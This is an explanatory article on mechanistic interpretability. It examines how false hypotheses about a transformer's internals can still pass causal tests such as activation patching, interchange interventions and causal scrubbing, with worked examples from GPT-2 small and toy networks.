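# Whether False Mechanistic Hypotheses Can Guide Interventions in Neural Networks

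## Mechanistic hypotheses and the ways they can be false

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine this behaviour, so engineers can print out every number in a language model and still not know how the model recalls that Paris is in France, or why it refuses to explain how to build a bomb. Researchers propose explanations of how such behaviour arises and use them to decide what to change in the network, such as which numbers to rewrite so that the model gives a different answer.

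Some of these accounts have turned out to be wrong, yet the changes they suggested have often worked anyway. Perhaps the account was right in the one respect that mattered, or perhaps it contributed nothing and a change made almost anywhere would have worked too. Telling these possibilities apart requires some vocabulary and one extra experiment that researchers often leave out.

### The parts of a transformer

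Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and other language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, which runs from the input to the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the stream to a shared memory because every layer reads from it and adds to it.

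Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes a weight for every earlier token and copies information from the ones with the most weight. The MLP then works on each token's vector separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and compresses the result back to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

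The arithmetic of one layer is a sum:

*stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP*

Every component in a transformer adds its output to the same stream, so researchers can ask how much any one of them contributed to the final answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this additive structure as a main reason transformers suit mechanistic analysis.

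A network's weights are numbers set by training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are numbers it computes from each prompt. An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Researchers often take a direction to stand for a concept. They measure how strongly the concept is present by multiplying the activation and the direction entry by entry and adding up the results.

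### What a mechanistic hypothesis asserts

A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour, what those parts represent and how they interact. A standard example explains why a language model given the sequence A B C A B tends to predict C. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues explained how a small transformer with two layers and no MLPs does this, and Barez and colleagues repeat the explanation. A head in the first layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of C contains the information that B came before it. A head in the second layer, known as an induction head, attends from the latest B to the position with that information and raises C's score.

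This explanation makes four kinds of claim. It specifies a location (two particular heads), a form of representation (information about each token, stored at the next position), an algorithm (find the match, then copy the token that followed it) and a unit of analysis (whole heads rather than neurons or directions). A circuit is a set of components and connections, like this one, that is said to carry out a particular task.

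The hypothesis also predicts that disabling the first head will deprive the second of the information it needs, so the model will lose its ability to continue repeated sequences. A description that does not predict the effects of such changes is not much use for choosing interventions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes falsifiability a condition for debugging a model through its internals, and finds that many current mechanistic interpretations do not meet it.

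Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two standards for explanations of a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer. A hypothesis can reproduce every output and still be false about the mechanism, just as two programs can sort a list identically by different methods. Explanatory faithfulness is therefore the relevant standard for a claim about mechanism.

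Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add two gaps in inference that are easy to overlook. Information can be present in an activation without the rest of the network using it. Disabling a component can also change a behaviour even if the component does a different job from the one the hypothesis assigns to it.

### Kinds of intervention

An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations or weights. Five kinds recur:

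- Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs.
- Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. A researcher might take an activation from "the capital of Italy is", insert it while the model processes "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome.
- Steering adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts one, while the model runs. A common recipe takes the average activation on examples that show a behaviour, subtracts the average on examples that don't, and uses the difference as the direction.
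- Weight editing rewrites selected weights so that, for instance, the model completes a statement about a person or place differently from then on.
- Unlearning also changes weights, but with the aim of removing knowledge or a capability. Removal is hard to confirm, because a model may have stopped expressing something that it could still be made to recover.

Ablation and patching serve mainly to test hypotheses, while the other three serve mainly to change what a model does. In practice, a team that edits a site and sees the behaviour change counts the result both as a working tool and as confirmation that the site was the right one.

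### Six ways to be wrong

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers in the field have regularly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. The mistakes come in at least six kinds.

- Wrong place: popular methods for editing facts in GPT-J, an open language model, change layers 4 to 9, but when Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts one at a time, many appeared to sit in other layers.
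- Wrong form of representation: a strong version of the "linear representation hypothesis" holds that networks represent every concept as a direction, and Sharkey and colleagues cite work that shows it to be false for some models.
- Wrong algorithm: people add numbers by carrying digits, but a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) turned out to use a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a pattern down into waves.
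- Wrong unit: early research looked for the concept behind each neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity.
- Wrong label: human annotators gave the same directions in BERT, an early language model, dramatically different meanings depending on which collection of texts supplied the examples they looked at.
- Incompleteness: a circuit can account for a model's right answers and miss most of its wrong ones.

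The last of these comes from *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, in which Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) re-examined one of the best-studied circuits. That circuit explains how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, picks the right name to finish a sentence in which one person gives something to another. They tested it, and several circuits found by automated methods, by replacing the activations in the rest of the network with their averages. The circuits chose the same name as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it gets right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it gets wrong. So the circuits capture how the task can be done but leave out much of what determines this model's choices.

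These errors have different practical consequences. If a hypothesis is wrong about location, the engineer intervenes on the wrong layer, which may or may not matter. If the label is wrong, the intervention may work reliably but change something other than what the engineer intended. If the hypothesis is incomplete, the intervention can leave another route to the same behaviour untouched, and tests on familiar inputs may not reveal that route.

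Deliberate simplifications don't belong on the list, even though they are inaccurate. For example, the sum given above for a transformer layer omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real transformers apply to the stream. Barez and colleagues omit it knowingly and explain that this causes few problems because, for a fixed input, most of the step folds into the neighbouring weights, leaving a single scaling factor. People who use this simplification know what it omits and have a reason to think the omission is tolerable, whereas someone who holds a false hypothesis lacks this knowledge.

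A hypothesis that describes only part of a mechanism can still be true, as long as it does not claim to be complete. Researchers have found a direction in several chat models that turns refusal of harmful requests up or down, so it is true that this direction influences refusal in those models. Barez and colleagues warn that the steering result does not support the much stronger claim that the direction is how the model represents refusal, since undiscovered structures may also affect refusal.

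The line between a false hypothesis and an incomplete one is not always sharp. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies on small networks trained on group operations, a family of abstract algebra problems. One team explained the learned algorithm using representation theory. A second team called that explanation incomplete and offered a different one. A third found both explanations incomplete and proposed a broader framework that includes them. Whether the first explanation was false or only incomplete depends on how much the first team meant to claim.

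### Why a successful intervention is not enough

Suppose a hypothesis places a behaviour in layer 6, and an edit to layer 6 changes the behaviour as planned. This supports the hypothesis only if an edit somewhere else would have done worse, and the successful edit is no evidence of that. Hase and colleagues tested ROME, a widely used method for rewriting single facts, at different layers of GPT-J. At layer 6, the layer ROME's inventors had chosen, the edits achieved on average 99% of the greatest possible improvement in the probability of the new answer. The figure was above 96% at the other layers tested from the first to the twenty-fifth, and fell below that only at the last layer. The near-perfect result at layer 6 is therefore, on its own, very little evidence about where facts are stored.

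The remedy is to repeat the intervention as a control, at a place chosen at random or by a rule that does not use the hypothesis, and compare the results. A badly designed control can mislead as much as having no control. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) demonstrates this most clearly, by re-examining a method for making Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, answer questions more truthfully. The method trains a simple classifier on the activations of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, selects the 16 heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, and pushes those heads' activations in the "true" direction.

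As a control, Wang and Veitch applied the same kind of push to random sets of 16 heads, and the chosen heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). This seemed to support the hypothesis, but the method had used the same activation statistics to choose the heads and to compute the push, so the random heads may have done worse only because their pushes were poor. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to search for the best possible edit at each set of heads. With these edits, the random sets often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to what training achieved when it could alter every head. They also edited 24 heads one at a time. Five of these heads each worked about as well as training the whole model, and none of the five had a high classifier score.

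This evidence comes from one model and one behaviour, and the chosen heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Still, before trusting an advantage over random sites, I would check whether the random sites got an equally good edit.

 (Correction to the last sentence, which came out garbled: it should read "Still, a gap over random sites means little until the random sites have had an equally good edit.")

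Other comparisons have favoured the hypothesis. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) presents a method that selects individual activations to steer. On commonsense and mathematics questions, Google's Gemma2-9B-it model averaged 83.96% with the method's selection and 79.08% with a random one. Given Wang and Veitch's result, a better edit at the random sites might close that gap.

The natural control for a direction is a random direction of the same size. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) also proposes a stricter control, which is a direction fitted by the same procedure but with the concept's labels scrambled. If this direction works as well as the original, the effect comes from the procedure and not from the concept.

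Even when controls confirm a hypothesis about where a model computes something, intervening there may do little. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied models that write a single wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation. In all five models they intervened on, the choice of sign formed mostly in the last quarter of the layers. Subtracting one direction corrected 13 of 14 new errors of one type in Llama-3.3-70B, while random directions and other layers had no effect. The same subtraction did almost nothing in Phi-4, where about 15 layers write the sign redundantly.

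Three questions follow for any intervention that a mechanistic hypothesis has inspired:

1. If the hypothesis is true, which part of the network should one change?
2. What happened when researchers changed it?
3. Would a choice made without the hypothesis have done as well?

Interventions can be compared on their side effects and the number of parameters they train, as well as on whether they hit their target. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning on human corrections with fine-tuning confined to layers picked out by a causal analysis. On a Qwen model, the confined version scored slightly worse on the burden that the corrections were meant to reduce (0.225 against 0.205, where lower is better), but it trained 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million and did less damage to behaviour that was already good. Results were mixed across five model families. Many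 studies offer no comparison at all, and Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's persistent faults. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether the hypothesis behind a successful intervention contributed anything.

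## Testing a hypothesis by intervening on the network

Comparing an intervention with interventions at random sites shows whether a hypothesis helped someone choose where to intervene, but researchers use other tests to check whether the hypothesis is true. Activation patching tests whether a component matters to a behaviour. Interchange interventions test whether the component holds a particular quantity, and causal scrubbing tests whether a whole explanation omits anything the model relies on. In each case the experimenter changes some activations and compares the output with what the hypothesis predicts. Several of the experimenter's choices can affect whether the hypothesis passes.

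### Activation patching

Activation patching starts with two similar prompts that call for different answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the experimenter saves its activations.
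2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris in the patched run, the component carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Researchers rescale it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the clean behaviour completely:

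*normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)*

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. Patching one attention head brings it to 2.5, so the head's effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. Patching another head brings it only to −1.7, an effect of 0.05. Repeating this for every head shows which heads matter.

This procedure restores clean information to a corrupted run. One can also copy a corrupted activation into a clean run to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two are not symmetric, because restoring tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour, while corrupting tests whether it is necessary.

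Suppose component C produces the answer only when A and B both supply the right input. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back, because B is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of them, restoring either A or B brings the answer back, but corrupting either one has no effect, because the other still works. A researcher who only corrupts components, one at a time, will therefore overlook A and B when either one is enough.

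Restoring can also mislead, because a component late in the network has already received clean information from everything before it. Restoring that component can bring back the answer even if earlier components did the important computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, though corruption shows that the model also needs the head and both words.

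Patching also reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, a component that detects that the answer is a country does the same thing in both runs, so patching does not reveal it. For the same reason, the results hold only for the kind of prompt tested.

### The indirect-object circuit and its backups

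GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out a circuit for this task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. It became a standard test case, and the re-examination of right and wrong answers described earlier also used it. On sentences of this type, the model prefers the correct name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

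The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John), use this information to steer later heads' attention away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues traced these links with path patching, a form of patching that affects only chosen routes through the network. This separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effects through other heads.

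Disabling all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, much less than expected given that these heads write the answer. Other heads had taken over, and Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential of them backup name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one of these, head 10.6, already attends to the correct name in the intact model but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. Its contribution rises to 0.21 when the name movers are disabled, while that of a randomly chosen head stays near zero.

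Backups account for only part of the recovery. GPT-2 small also has two "negative" heads that lower the score of the correct name. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), they lower it less once the name movers stop promoting that name, and this accounts for 39% of the recovery. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, which encourages redundancy, but they left the question open.

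*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds compensation beyond this circuit, across model sizes and families, though it is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate from other work that backups compensate for about 70% of a lost contribution. That leaves a noticeable drop, whereas the drop for the name movers was very small.

Ablation can therefore mislead in two ways. A researcher who sees a 5% drop might conclude that the name movers hardly matter, and so reject a true hypothesis about the intact model. Measuring each head's direct contribution before removing anything reduces this risk. An engineer who wants to stop the model from naming the recipient could disable the right heads and achieve almost nothing, because the backups also need to be found and disabled.

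Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for both faithfulness and completeness. To test faithfulness, they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation, and the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer to the full model's logit difference (a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46), but it diverged from the model when they removed heads. The full circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. When they searched for the most damaging set, however, they found a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

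The circuit that patching finds also depends on how the input is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda tried to rediscover this circuit, they found different heads by replacing a name than by adding random noise to it, the corruption used in the causal tracing of facts. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. On ordinary sentences the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, but under noise they split it between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. The results also depended on which word was corrupted. Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three name movers with almost every technique, while corrupting the second "John" missed most of them.

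Even with these gaps, the circuit suggested a useful intervention on the input. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of cases in which the model rated the wrong name as more likely rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the errors came from repeating "Mary" and not from the extra sentence itself. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this intervention without knowing the circuit.

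### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

To test a claim about what a component represents, researchers first write the hypothesis as a small program. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that computes its value from the others. The network is a causal model whose variables are its activations. The hypothesis is a much smaller causal model, called the high-level model. An alignment assigns each high-level variable to a part of the network and gives a rule for translating that part's activations into the variable's values.

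Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses the example of a network that adds three numbers correctly. The proposed high-level model has two intermediate variables, S (the sum of the first two numbers) and w (the third number), and outputs S + w. The alignment maps S to a hidden unit called L3.

An interchange intervention takes a variable's value from one input and inserts it while the model processes another. Take [1, 3, 5] as the main input and [4, 5, 6] as the source of the replacement. In the high-level model S changes from 4 to 9 and w remains 5, so the output should change from 9 to 14. The experimenter then makes the matching change in the network by copying L3's activation from the second input into the run on the first. Several results are possible:

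| Network's output after the swap | What it suggests about L3 |
|---|---|
| 14 | It holds the sum of the first two numbers, as claimed |
| 9 | It holds nothing that affects the answer here |
| 11 | It holds only the second number |
| 15 | It holds the sum of all three numbers |

Any output other than 14 refutes the claim that L3 plays the role of S, even though the network adds perfectly on ordinary inputs. If the output were 9 and L3 turned out to contain the sum without the rest of the network using it, the result would be an example of the gap that Hu and colleagues describe.

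One correct output is weak support, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. An exact match requires 100% accuracy. Some swaps are uninformative. For example, if the second input were [2, 2, 6], S would be 4 in both cases and the predicted output would not change. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which applied the method to trained language networks, therefore concentrates on pairs where the swap changes the output.

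If the test fails, the high-level model may be wrong, the alignment may be wrong, or both. The network might still add the first two numbers but store the result somewhere else, or spread it over several units. Stanford AI Lab points out that the number of possible alignments is astronomically large, so researchers use other methods to find plausible candidates. To allow for variables spread over several units, Geiger and colleagues use distributed interchange interventions, in which the experimenter converts the activations to new coordinates, swaps values there and converts the result back. A variable can then correspond to a direction across many neurons, but searching a wider range of alignments also increases the chance of a misleading match.

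### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter picks a variable and swaps its value. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a stricter test, in which the experimenter simultaneously changes everything the hypothesis allows them to change.

Suppose a model receives three numbers, and we hypothesize that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second number, and component D checks whether either condition holds. Under this hypothesis, the third number and component C don't affect the output. If the hypothesis is right, then while the model processes (5, 6, 7), we can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4) without changing the output, because the first number is greater than 3 in both inputs. We can also replace C's activation with its activation on any other input.

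The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component that is important under the hypothesis, it picks a random input that agrees with the original on the relevant property, and at the others it picks any random input. Replacements accumulate, since the inputs to a replaced activation may themselves have been replaced. The experimenter then measures how much of the model's performance remains, on a scale where 100% is the intact model and 0% is a baseline such as randomly shuffled labels.

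Redwood Research tests the claim that a component carries no relevant information about a particular input by replacing the component's activation with its activation on another input. The replacement is a normal value for the component but carries no information about the original input. Setting the component to zero tests something else, because later layers may never normally receive that value. Using an average removes the component's usual variation.

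The team first tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets balances. They proposed an explanation of which heads deliver the answer and how each obtains it. Partial versions of the explanation preserved 88% and 84% of performance, but the full version preserved only 72%. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, up to 51 different inputs in a single run here. It can therefore fail in more ways, so a higher score can mean only that a hypothesis is less detailed.

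The second trial tested the opening section's hypothesis about induction heads, using a two-layer model and web text. The simple account, in which one head passes on the previous token and another matches it, recovered only 35% of performance. The team then revised the account so that the induction head could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and information could travel by more routes. This version recovered 86%. The simple account included components that matter, but it left out much of what this model does with them.

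*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* checked the method on a program whose workings were already known. The program adds four digits in a fixed order, and the study tested 24 hypotheses about that order. The correct hypothesis gave an error of 0, compared with 68.2 for random labels, and the error grew as hypotheses had more wrong steps. The study also built examples of false hypotheses that pass the test.

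The test requires a dataset with enough inputs that agree on each property, and some properties are too rare for that. It also can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data, so someone who mistakes a detector of one for a detector of the other will get the same score as someone who identifies it correctly.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, later wrote that its negative results persuaded the team to abandon interpretability work. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples. In reply, another commenter reported that explanations of small modular-arithmetic networks had held up quite well under a hand-built version of causal scrubbing. Shlegeris also suggests judging methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks. By that standard, a false hypothesis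 could still be useful if a method based on it outperforms one that ignores it.

### Why a faithfulness score needs its conditions

Researchers often summarise these tests in one number, such as "this circuit recovers 97% of the behaviour". In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard observe that studies seldom report the uncertainty of these results. They treat a circuit as a product of both the model and the method used to find it, so changing the sample of prompts or the threshold may yield a different circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* had already applied formal statistical tests to six published circuits, checking whether each preserves the behaviour, confines it to a few components and contains no unnecessary ones.

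Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds a statistical layer that works with any of these tests. The method, CIF for short, treats a score as an average over two distributions, both of which the researcher must declare: the inputs and the interventions. In symbols,

*score = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π*

Here D is the distribution of inputs, Π is the distribution of interventions, and Y is the result of a single test on a scale from 0 to 1. For interchange interventions, Y is 1 when the network and the high-level model agree and 0 when they don't.

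If the researcher fixes the number of tests, *n*, in advance, a standard bound gives a margin of error of √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*), where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. A margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 tests. In practice, people check results as they come in and stop once the results seem convincing, which invalidates that margin. CIF instead uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that stay valid however often researchers check the results. It also lets researchers test likely failures more often, then reweights the results so that the average still applies to the distribution they declared.

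Asiaee's main demonstration uses a network that recognises handwritten digits. He built simplified versions that keep 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then tested whether each responded to interventions as the original did. In every test, each retained unit had a fixed probability of receiving its activation from a different image. Changing that probability changed the verdict:

| How the simplified version was built | Agreement at swap probability 0.1 | Agreement at swap probability 0.5 |
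|---|---|---|
| Merging units with fitted linear maps | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keeping the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Keeping units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

At the lower probability, CIF certified all three versions as agreeing with the original at least 90% of the time, but at the higher probability it certified none. Both results are valid because they describe different populations of interventions. Reporting only one of them would make the simplifications look faithful or poor, depending on which was chosen. The measure of agreement also mattered at a swap probability of 0.5, where two measures gave 0.674 and 0.578 in one comparison. At 0.2 or below, the choice of measure made no detectable difference.

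In the last row, which also serves as a control, units kept at random scored 0.954, so high agreement under mild swaps is weak evidence that a method chose the right units. Such comparisons also need error margins. At the higher probability, merging beat random selection by 0.033 when Asiaee tested both on the same cases. The simplest confidence sequence had a margin of 0.067, too wide to rule out a tie, while one that adapts to the variability of the results had a margin of 0.016. In his experiments, the adaptive sequence also cut the number of tests needed for certification by a factor of 10 to 30.

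Asiaee then returned to the indirect-object task and, on corrupted prompts, restored the clean-prompt activations of circuits of 3 to 13 heads. All of them recovered between 0.959 and 0.972 of the logit difference, and the three name movers alone passed the 0.90 threshold after 110 tests. These estimates are precise but barely distinguish a circuit of three heads from one of thirteen. Heimersheim and Nanda's warning about late components probably explains this, since restored name movers already carry the results of all the earlier computation. Asiaee says that CIF estimates a score reliably but does not establish that an explanation captures the right causal structure.

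CIF adds three things to a single faithfulness score: a stated population of inputs and interventions, an uncertainty range that remains valid under repeated checking, and a correction for trying many candidates and reporting the best. The stated population is the most useful to anyone who plans to act on a hypothesis. A high score under mild swaps is weak evidence about an edit that overwrites half a layer, so the tested interventions should resemble the planned one.

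A certified average doesn't rule out rare failures. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a stricter check: whether replacing the activations outside the circuit with any that could arise from a defined range of inputs would push the output beyond a set tolerance. Passing this check rules out all failures within that range, but guarantees nothing for inputs outside it.

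## How a false hypothesis can pass causal tests

A hypothesis scores well on an intervention test when the network responds as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis may still be wrong about how the network works on ordinary inputs, because an intervention can produce the predicted response by a route that the network never otherwise uses. A network with three hidden units is enough to show how this happens.

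### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Suppose a network receives a number *x* and has to output the same number. It computes three hidden values and combines two of them:

*h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x*

*output = 2h₂ + h₃*

The answer comes entirely from *h₃*. The output does not depend on *h₁*, although *h₁* also contains *x*. The output gives *h₂* double weight, but *h₂* is 0 for every input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) calls a direction like *h₁* causally disconnected and one like *h₂* dormant.

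A researcher who can't see this proposes that the network represents *x* along the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mix of *h₁* and *h₂*. The hypothesis is false, since *v* omits the only value that matters. The natural test is subspace patching, which replaces an activation's component along one direction and leaves the rest alone:

*patched = base + (source · v − base · v) v*

Take *x* = −1 as the base input and *x* = 1 as the source:

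1. The base activation is (−1, 0, −1), and the network outputs −1.
2. The source activation is (1, 0, 1), and the network outputs 1.
3. Their components along *v* are −1/√2 and 1/√2, a difference of √2.
4. Adding √2 times *v*, which is (1, 1, 0), to the base gives (0, 1, −1).
5. The output is now 2 × 1 − 1 = 1.

The patch has turned −1 into 1, just as the false hypothesis predicts. Patching the units themselves gives a different picture:

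| What the researcher patches | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| *h₁* alone | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| *h₂* alone | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Both *h₁* and *h₂* | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| *h₃* alone | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction *v* | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |

Patching along a direction works only if the activation along that direction differs between the two inputs and affects the output. Here *h₁* differs between the inputs and *h₂* affects the output. Patching along their sum uses the variation in *h₁* to activate *h₂*.

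Testing more pairs of inputs won't reveal the mistake. For any base *a* and source *b*, the patch adds (*b* − *a*)/2 to both *h₁* and *h₂*, so the output becomes (*b* − *a*) + *a* = *b*. The false hypothesis therefore has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Ablation supports it too. Removing the component along *v* leaves (*x*/2, −*x*/2, *x*), and the output is −*x* + *x* = 0. The dormant unit is cancelling the *x* that is still in *h₃*, although the result looks as if *x* has been erased.

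The third row of the table does show the error. The direction *v* lies entirely within *h₁* and *h₂*, yet fully replacing both has no effect.

### The same illusion in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in the indirect-object circuit, where S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers in layers 9 to 11 away from the repeated name. Much of the signal from the S-inhibition heads concerns whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. A single direction might carry this information, since there are only two possibilities.

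They looked for one using distributed alignment search (DAS), which keeps the model's weights fixed and uses training to find a direction that, when patched, changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. They searched in the residual stream after layer 8, which the signal has to pass through, and in the hidden neurons of layer 8's MLP, which is not part of the circuit. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names.

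| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Prompts on which the preferred name switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |

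A reduction above 100% means the model usually came to prefer the wrong name. Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, a large effect for one component, but patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Removing the part of each direction that has no influence on later computation made little difference to the effect of the residual-stream direction but cut the effect of the MLP direction by more than two thirds.

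The most informative control replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. The search still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. Random weights contain no learned information about the order of names, so a successful search can't show that a layer represents that order.

Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion to be common. An MLP's hidden layer is usually four times as wide as the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on what the MLP writes back. These dimensions still carry information from the stream. For almost any direction in the stream, some pattern of hidden activations would also write to it. An idle MLP between two communicating components can therefore contain both a direction that carries the information without affecting the output and a direction that would affect the output if activated. The argument is informal, and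 they demonstrated the illusion in only two settings. The second was factual recall, where such a patch is equivalent to an edit to the weights. They recommend searching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking how a patch produces its effect.

The developers of DAS replied, in part, that a direction found this way remains useful because it still predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it (summarised in Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*).

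The three-unit network partly supports this, since patching along the illusory direction *v* does set the output to 1. But the patch leaves *h₃* at −1, so any other part of the network that reads *h₃* would still use the old value. Removing *v* would also fail to erase *x* from the network, because *x* remains available in *h₃*.

### Activations that never occur naturally

In the patched activation (0, 1, −1), *h₂* has a value that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined how often interventions create such activations and when this undermines the conclusions. It tested three methods: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites activations as sums of learned directions), and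 DAS. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

Patching coordinates from one natural activation into another can produce an unnatural one, and this is hard to avoid. Suppose all natural activations lie in a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that this can happen for natural regions of almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

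A test that produces an unnatural activation can still be valid. In the three-unit network, *h₁* and *h₃* always match, so even the correct patch, on *h₃* alone, produces a state that never occurs without intervention, (−1, 0, 1). This patch still changes the output through the network's normal route. Patching *h₁* alone also produces an unnatural state, but it doesn't change the output because nothing downstream uses *h₁*.

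Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless to a claim about a computation if that computation gives the same result with or without it. Examples are a change that the next layer's weights cancel out and a change in the size of a value when later layers use only its sign. Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim. A change that doesn't affect a layer's output can still mislead someone studying the individual weights inside that layer.

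Harmful divergence switches on a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues illustrate it with a small classifier that receives four numbers (*a, b, c, d*) and has three units. Each unit uses a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with 0:

*u₁ = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)*

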